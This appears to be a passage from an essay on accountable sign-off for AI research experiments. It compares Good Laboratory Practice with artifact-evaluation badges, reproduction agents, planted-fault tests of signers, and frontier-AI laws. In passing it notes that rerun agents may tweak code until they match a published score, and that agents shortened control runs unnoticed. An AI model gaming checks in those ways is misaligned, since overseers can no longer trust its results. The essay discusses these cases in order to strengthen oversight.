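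In the running example, the researcher could truthfully tell NeurIPS that the report gives error bars and training details for the winning variant. The question about computing might reveal more, because if the researcher reported the whole project, a reader would see 600 GPU-hours behind a comparison that needed 30 and might ask what the rest were for. Ding and colleagues address selection more directly when they audit research agents, by treating disclosure of how a result was selected as a separate item.

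### How the method compares with GLP

| | GLP | Artifact evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| When the check happens | During the study, and again on the final report | Usually after the conference accepts the paper |
| Discarded runs | In the archive, if they belong to the study | Invisible unless the authors include them |
| Person responsible | A named study director | The authors as a group |
| Cost of failure | The FDA can reject the study or disqualify the laboratory | The paper goes without a badge but still appears |
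| Hours per study | 12 for the 30-run confirmation, before any independent inspection | About 24 of volunteers' time, at eight hours a review |

The last row uses assumed figures for both methods, and a real animal study would take far longer than 12 hours. Still, artifact evaluation doesn't seem especially light per study. Its main advantage is that a research group doesn't need a permanent quality assurance unit, an archivist or written procedures for everything. It also moves much of the work from the researchers to volunteers.

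When a review happens matters more than how many hours it takes. A GLP inspector who sees a bad restart can have it corrected while the study is running. An artifact committee opens the files after the authors have written their conclusions and the conference has accepted the paper.

### How a lucky variant could earn its badges

Suppose the researcher in the running example publishes the winning variant and packages only its 30 runs. Uploading the code, data, seeds and scores to a permanent archive earns the Available badge. Clear instructions and a working program earn Functional, and tidy code that others can apply to their own models earns Reusable. The evaluators then rerun all 30 jobs with the original seeds, get the same scores, and award Results Reproduced. The researcher can earn these badges without mentioning the other 19 variants or their 570 runs.

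The work would meet ACM's definitions for all of those badges, but the improvement could still be due to chance, because the best of 20 useless variants will often pass its test. Rerunning it with the same seeds would almost always reproduce the lucky result.

Results Replicated is the only badge that could show that the result was due to luck, because an independent team would write its own code and train new models. But it requires a separate study, which a committee can't complete in three weeks. EuroSys doesn't offer it, and neither does OOPSLA, a programming conference, under SPLASH's 2026 rules.

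Keita and Homan propose revealing the hidden runs with monitoring software that researchers can't alter. The software would send a record of each run it monitors, including those that fail or stop early, to an independent service, which would sign the record with a key the researchers don't hold. In the running example, the signed record would show that 600 runs took place and the report used 30. Keita and Homan's working version, K-Veritas, never reads the training data, so a company could use it on confidential work. It can't detect runs started outside it. A company could largely close that gap by letting agents reach its GPUs only through one scheduler, but a conference has no such control over its authors' computers.

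### Agents that rerun papers

Agents could do much of the volunteers' work. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) reviews tests in which agents typically reproduced 20 to 40 percent of results. *RECLAIM* (2026) shows how much their success depends on what authors release.

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
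| Code and data, so the agent must train the model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

RECLAIM had verified that the first group of papers came with everything needed for a reproduction, so missing files don't explain the failures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strongest agent tested overall, and the best closed models would probably do better.

Better packaging helps a great deal. In *ReproBridge* (November 2026), coding agents first rebuilt each paper's artifact to include a prepared software environment, guides and programs to launch the experiments. All four models tested then averaged more than 90 percent success, including those that had done worse with the original code. Removing the code or the environment setup reduced success the most. The study didn't test whether people also find the rebuilt artifacts easier to use, or measure the full cost of making and maintaining them.

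These success rates affect how likely it is that a failed rerun indicates a faulty paper. Suppose that the code in one paper out of ten doesn't produce the published numbers, and that an agent never reproduces such a paper. If the agent succeeds on 45 percent of the sound papers, its overall rate will be about 41 percent, as in RECLAIM's best case, and only about one in six of its failures will involve a faulty paper. If it succeeds on 90 percent of the sound papers, about half of its failures will involve a faulty one. Conferences should therefore respond to a failed rerun by asking the authors questions, and wait for the answers before judging the paper.

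Awarding a badge also takes judgment. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two people separately reviewed 24 artifacts and agreed on the final badge in only 54.2 percent of cases. They disagreed because the rules were unclear about, for example, whether Functional requires a full reproduction or just a representative run. After clarifying the rules, the reviewers agreed on all 24, though these were the same artifacts that had prompted the changes. Wu and colleagues then built an agent that follows the clarified rules, and on 60 other artifacts its badge matched the human consensus 70.56 percent of the time. The agent is useful for a first review but too unreliable for a final decision.

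In an automated rerun, an agent that knows the published score can keep adjusting the code until it gets that score. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues have the agent record every repair on a five-level scale, from running the code as documented to changing what the experiment does. Fixing a file path is acceptable, but an artifact that needs a change to what the experiment does can't earn the Functional badge.

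The same rule would stop an evaluator from restoring the four shortened controls to full length, though a careful evaluator might notice the difference in the settings and report it.

Conferences have begun using these tools. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites one project that reproduced 2,200 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and another that deployed an evaluation agent at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. At that scale, organisers could check papers before accepting them, which would remove one of the method's main weaknesses.

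### What rerunning can replace

GLP requires detailed records partly because repeating an animal study is slow, expensive and hard on the animals. Some of those records matter less when a rerun takes one GPU-hour. A company that keeps the exact code, data, seeds and software environment can regenerate a lost table of intermediate scores. It can also have another team recompute a number that a manager doubts, which is better evidence than a signature on the original number.

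A rerun can't show what the agents tried and abandoned, who allowed them to change a setting, or whether anyone saw the scores before settling on the analysis. Reviewers can learn these things only if someone recorded them at the time. A rerun also can't show that a benchmark measures what the report claims it does.

Some experiments are also too large to repeat. D'Elia and colleagues report that several artifacts could run only on the authors' own machines, which forces evaluators to trust equipment the authors control. They expect access to GPUs to become a bigger problem as more papers depend on AI. If a study uses a company's hosted model, nobody can rerun it exactly once the company withdraws that version of the model.

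### Why open research may be better off with badges

For published academic work, artifact evaluation is probably a better choice than GLP. A university group of four people can't staff an independent quality assurance unit, and GLP paperwork averages about two full-time jobs per organisation. Anyone can run public code years later, including rivals with a motive to find mistakes, and a GLP archive doesn't get that scrutiny. Readers who can check a result themselves have less need for a named person to vouch for it.

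Critics usually object that authors have little reason to take part. Badges don't bring citations, and *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the benefits of a good artifact are often indirect. D'Elia and colleagues favor eventually making some form of evaluation mandatory, with exemptions for papers that involve industry. But strict rules could deter people from valuable work. At a 2023 discussion among systems researchers, recorded in the *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (2023), some participants feared that badges would discourage students from projects that couldn't earn all of them.

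A conference could partly address that concern by requiring two small additions and leaving the other badges optional. Authors would list every variant they tried, with the number of runs for each. If the experiment needed little enough compute, evaluators would also repeat the main comparison with new seeds, which would test the result as well as the code. Rerunning the winning variant would take another 30 GPU-hours.

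The argument is much weaker for research inside companies. If a company uses a result to train its next model but never publishes it, no outsider can rerun the code or notice that 19 variants are missing. The company would still need a protocol, a complete log and a named person accountable for the result.

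## Telling a substantive sign-off from a nominal one

A company can have a protocol, a complete log and a named researcher and still collect only nominal sign-offs. A substantive sign-off depends on what the signer checked, so the most direct test is to change what the signer finds and see whether the decision changes.

### Five tests and how people can game them

| Test | What it measures | How people can game it |
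|---|---|---|
| Plant faults in some studies and see which ones the signer refuses | Whether the decision depends on the records | Learn what the plants look like, or get a tip-off |
| Count the studies refused or sent back | Whether refusal ever happens | Send reports back over typing errors, or fix real problems privately before the official review |
| Compare review time with the amount to review | Whether a proper review was possible | Leave the records open on a screen |
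| Have an outsider reconstruct a result from the records alone | Whether the records are complete and support the report | Tidy the chosen study in advance |
| Question the signer without notes | Whether the signer understands the study | Memorise a summary, perhaps one written by an agent |

A test that uses planted faults should also include clean studies, because a signer who refuses everything will catch every planted fault. Suppose a signer refuses 14 of 20 studies with a planted fault and one of 20 without. The difference of 65 percentage points shows that the signer's decision depends on what is in the records. If the two rates were the same, the sign-off would be nominal for those faults, even if the signer refused half of all studies.

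In the running example, the quality assurance unit could plant a realistic error by training one control model for only 6,000 steps. It should do this in a copy of the study, because a false entry in the real log would damage the evidence the log exists to protect. It should also tell the signer about the planted error before anyone relies on the report.

Refusals are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many studies have serious faults. If one study in ten has a serious fault and the signer catches 70 percent of them, the chance of 40 approvals in a row is 0.93^40, or about 5 percent. If only one study in 100 has such a fault, the chance is about 75 percent. A company that doesn't know its fault rate should look at the reasons for each refusal and what changed afterwards.

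Review time is most useful for ruling out a proper review. A researcher who signs after 20 minutes can't have properly examined eight restarts if that takes 80 minutes. Comparing review times across studies also helps, because someone who spends 20 minutes on every study, whether no runs crashed or 20 did, probably isn't responding to the records.

Some laboratories already do reconstructions routinely. At the German Mouse Clinic, which studies genetically altered mice, an in-house statistician reproduces every analysis and figure before publication, according to a chapter in *Good Research Practice in Non-Clinical Pharmacology and Biomedicine* (Bespalov, Michel and Steckler, 2020). But reconstruction mainly tests the records, and a company can keep excellent records that its signer never opens. To test the signer as well, an outsider could pick one statement from the attestation, such as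 the number of training steps, and check whether it is true. Choosing the study at random after it has closed makes it harder to prepare for the check.

Questioning works best when it goes beyond the facts in the summary. An evaluator could pick one of the eight restarts and ask why it didn't affect the comparison, or ask what finding would have made the researcher refuse to sign. A researcher who can't answer the second question may never have considered refusing. Some people remember details badly, so the evaluator should let a researcher who struggles to answer open the records and try again.

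### What 14 faults out of 20 can show

A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted faults has a detection rate of 70 percent, but luck could easily have made it higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. With *p* = 0.7, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 0.67 ± 0.19,

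or about 48 to 85 percent. The reviewer may therefore miss as few as one fault in seven or as many as half. Finding 70 of 100 plants would narrow the range to between 60 and 78 percent.

Even the wide range is useful for estimating how many real faults the same reviewer misses. If the reviewer finds seven in a year, a 70 percent rate suggests there were about ten. The interval puts the total between about eight and 15.

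That estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. The reviewer might have found 14 of 16 ordinary faults, such as wrong settings, and none of four unusual ones, such as a benchmark that rewards the wrong behaviour. Four planted faults of one kind are also too few to show that a reviewer is good at finding that kind, because someone who catches only half of such faults will still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

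Novel faults are a harder problem because the company can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. If agents invent a new shortcut next month, last month's 70 percent won't apply to it. The company can broaden the test by asking another team, or another developer's model, to design some of the planted faults, and by reusing real faults that earlier reviewers missed.

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so a test with a fault in every second study may overstate how many faults the reviewer would normally catch. Planting a fault in one study out of ten would be more realistic, but a researcher who signs ten studies a month would then need 20 months to see 20 planted faults. A company could get an answer sooner by combining results from several reviewers, though the average wouldn't identify the weak ones.

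### Penalties for a false signature

A signer may take more care if a false signature has consequences. In the United States, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency commits a felony and can go to prison for up to five years. Under a 1992 law, the FDA must also permanently debar anyone convicted of a felony connected with a drug's development or approval. A debarred person can't work in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application.

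These penalties can apply to a study director personally, but prosecutors have to prove what the director knew. Someone who signed "approved" without opening the records can argue that they didn't know the data were false. That defence is much weaker if they signed "I examined all eight restarts", because they know whether they did.

Laws on frontier AI put the duty on the company. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow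 it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly give the state a summary of any assessments of risks from internal use.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that breaks the ban faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for counting as "large". According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while amending the bill.

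That exception gives a company some reason to want substantive sign-offs. Suppose it announces that variant 14 makes its models less likely to evade control, but the evidence depends on the four shortened control runs. If nobody compared training lengths, a court might find the statement unreasonable. But the company could also present a nominal signature as proof of care, so the state's lawyers would need to see what the signer had checked.

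SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report and monthly updates on the investigation. A researcher in such a job who refused to sign and was overruled might be protected, but most people who sign off on ordinary training studies probably wouldn't be.

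The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its disclosure duties are similar, but the maximum penalty is $3 million for violations after the first. The amended bill published by the New York State Senate also requires large developers to name three contacts, who receive inquiries from officials but don't vouch for any report. A company that leaves false information in this filing can be fined $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

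New York could still go further by requiring a named signer. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the state's financial regulator has broad power to write rules under the Act. That regulator already requires senior executives of financial companies to sign an annual cybersecurity statement, which would serve as a precedent.

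The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but no named person has to sign the evaluation. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, do require a declaration with the signer's name and position, but it covers the system's compliance rather than an individual study. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

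| | Study sent to the FDA | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the penalty | Company and individuals | Company | Company | Company |
| Largest penalty | Prison and permanent debarment for individuals | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation | 3% of revenue or €15 million |
| Named person behind a study or report | Study director | None | None | None |

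An early version of the California Legislature's earlier bill, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came closer to personal liability. It would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The governor vetoed a later version. Even under the stricter early version, the executive would have certified the company's compliance as a whole and depended on whoever checked each study.

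The state laws may also change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). For now, a company that wants a named person to answer for a study has to create that duty through employment contracts and its own rules.

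### Good records of a badly designed study

A signer could pass all five tests and still approve a study that could not answer its question. Critics of GLP made this argument over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics and food-can linings that acts like a weak form of the hormone oestrogen. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, objected that American and European regulators had declared BPA safe mainly because of a few industry-funded GLP studies. The regulators had given much less weight to hundreds of academic studies, many of which reported harm to animals at low doses.

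Myers and colleagues pointed out that GLP governs record-keeping and doesn't ensure that a study uses a good design, sensitive tests or current methods. Two of the GLP studies included positive controls, which are animals given something already known to have the effect in question. The oestrogenic drug they were given had no effect, so the experiments had failed, and finding no effect from BPA meant very little. Another study used rats that responded only to doses of an oestrogen more than 100 times those in contraceptive pills.

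On this view, GLP did harm because regulators treated good paperwork as a sign of good science, and so preferred weak experiments to better ones.

Rochelle Tyl, who directed the study that Myers and colleagues criticised in most detail, defended it point by point in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). Tyl argued that many academic studies were small and used measures that nobody had linked to lasting harm. One influential study had six or seven males in each group. Others injected BPA, although people mostly swallow it and their bodies then inactivate most of it. Larger studies had failed to reproduce the low-dose effects, and Tyl's mice did respond to oestrogen, including at doses below the positive-control dose.

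Industry groups stressed the value of records. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, noted that regulators can audit the raw data of a GLP study, while journal reviewers rarely see any. They agreed that GLP shouldn't be the only criterion for accepting evidence, and Myers and colleagues didn't want to abolish it for industry studies. The two sides disagreed over how much extra weight a GLP study deserves.

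The dispute also happened to try out two of the five tests. *Good Laboratory Practices* (Tyl, 2010) reports that FDA auditors spent 11 days in 2009 inspecting the records of Tyl's rat and mouse studies and had no findings about the studies. Yet the published paper had said some mice were about 14 weeks old. *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (Vom Saal and Myers, 2010) pointed out that Tyl had told an FDA hearing they were 24 weeks old and later gave 18 weeks in print. Their age mattered because prostates grow with age, and the critics thought the untreated animals' prostates were suspiciously heavy.

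Tyl explained that the first figure was approximate and that the animals ranged from 16 to 19 weeks. Opponents' questions had revealed a mistake in the paper that the audit apparently led to no finding about. But the answer at the hearing didn't match the corrected range either, which is a good reason to check a signer's spoken answers against the records before drawing conclusions.

Later work hasn't settled whether low doses of BPA are harmful. A large American government study, CLARITY-BPA, combined a two-year GLP experiment on rats with academic tests on animals raised in the same conditions. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* reports that the GLP part found no consistent effects at low doses and that its positive control worked. Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025), in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory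 insights*, argue that even the effects at the highest dose weren't harmful, though one of the three works for the plastics maker Covestro.

After considering academic and GLP studies together, the European Food Safety Authority reached a very different conclusion and cut the daily intake it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000 (EFSA, 2023). Germany's risk-assessment agency opposed the change, according to *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies over the 20,000-Fold Lowering* (2024), which supports EFSA. Better records could show what happened to each animal, but they couldn't settle which changes count as harm or which studies deserve the most weight.

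An AI company could repeat the regulators' alleged mistake by treating signed studies as automatically better. Suppose a fully documented study finds that variant 14 doesn't make models more deceptive, but its test questions are so easy that they can't reveal deception. Because the study is signed, managers may dismiss a dozen exploratory results suggesting that the variant does increase deception.

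The best reply to the critics is to judge the design separately from the records. Someone outside the team should review the design before the researcher signs the protocol. The study should also have a positive control, such as a model that researchers have trained to deceive. If the test can't detect deception in that model, its failure to find any in variant 14 is not evidence that variant 14 is honest. A review summarised by Schmidt (2012), in *Judging the Data*, similarly recommended that regulators combine the best parts of peer review and GLP because neither is enough alone.

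### Blame without control

Another objection is that sign-off can be unfair to the signer. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing emergency.

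The responsible researcher could easily end up in this position. Agents wrote the code and shortened the controls while the researcher slept. Managers set the deadline and decided how many studies the researcher signed, and another company may have trained the agents. But if the result turns out to be wrong, only the researcher's name is on the report. Better records could make this worse by showing exactly which warning the researcher missed. A company might come to prefer an overworked signer, who approves everything and can be dismissed when something fails.

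GLP partly answers this objection by giving managers duties too. An AI company could go further and have a manager sign a matching statement for each study. The manager would state that the researcher had enough time, could see every record, could stop the runs and could refuse to sign without being punished. If the researcher had 40 studies that month, the manager would have to explain how there was enough time for each one.

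Researchers should face personal penalties for knowingly false statements about what they checked, while the company should answer for faults they missed in good faith. The company should use planted-fault results to improve workloads and tools rather than to punish low scores, because reviewers who fear punishment have a strong reason to find out where the faults are planted. An outside evaluator can test whether the right to refuse sign-off is real by asking what happened to the last person who used it.

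These measures won't help if nobody at the company can judge an agent's method. In that case, the company should avoid decisions that depend on the method, rather than look for someone willing to sign.

### What the full rules would cost

The estimate below extends the earlier figures for planning, reporting and ten-minute checks of each run. The hours for independent staff are assumptions that a company should replace with figures from its own records.

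| Task | 30-run confirmation | All 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the study and approve the protocol | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Independent review of the design | 2 | 2 |
| Check the runs | 5 | 100 |
| Questions, report and signature | 4 | 4 |
| Quality assurance staff watch the runs | 2 | 6 |
| Quality assurance staff compare the report with the log | 3 | 10 |
| Planted faults and questioning, averaged over all studies | 1 | 1 |
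| Total | 20 hours | 126 hours |

If the team would have spent four hours on informal planning and reading anyway, the full rules add 16 hours to the confirmation and 122 hours to the larger study. At $150 an hour for staff, the extra work on the confirmation costs $2,400, while its 30 GPU-hours would cost $90 at $3 each. People used to cheap experiments may find the extra cost hard to accept, even if the result will influence a training run that costs millions.

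Setup would take more effort. The German Mouse Clinic's quality system, which follows a general international standard instead of GLP, took the most effort in the two years before its certification in 2014. Its staff report that the system later ran more efficiently. They also describe an earlier project in which the only list matching tissue samples to mice was on someone's personal device, which delayed the analysis by more than four weeks. The clinic has an interest in presenting its system as a success, but the example shows that poor records cause delays.

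Teams are likely to avoid these rules more because of the delay than because of the hours of work. If the confirmation runs on Monday evening, a team without the rules could use the result on Tuesday morning. Under the rules, the researcher would spend Tuesday and part of Wednesday on the review and report, and quality assurance staff would finish on Wednesday afternoon. The agents could complete another 1,200 exploratory runs over those two nights.

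A team that makes one such decision a quarter would lose about 3 percent of its working days to waiting. A team that makes one every week would lose 40 percent, and would probably start calling its studies exploratory, using results without citing them, or signing without reading. Queues lengthen the wait. If one researcher can direct 10 confirmations a month but receives 12, after six months 12 studies will be waiting, which is more than a month's work.

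The company can watch for avoidance by comparing its training decisions with its register of studies. If more and more decisions rest on results without full records, the rules cover too much or there are too few signers. The company could also let teams use an unsigned result provisionally in small experiments, but have the scheduler block any large training run that depends on it until the researcher signs.
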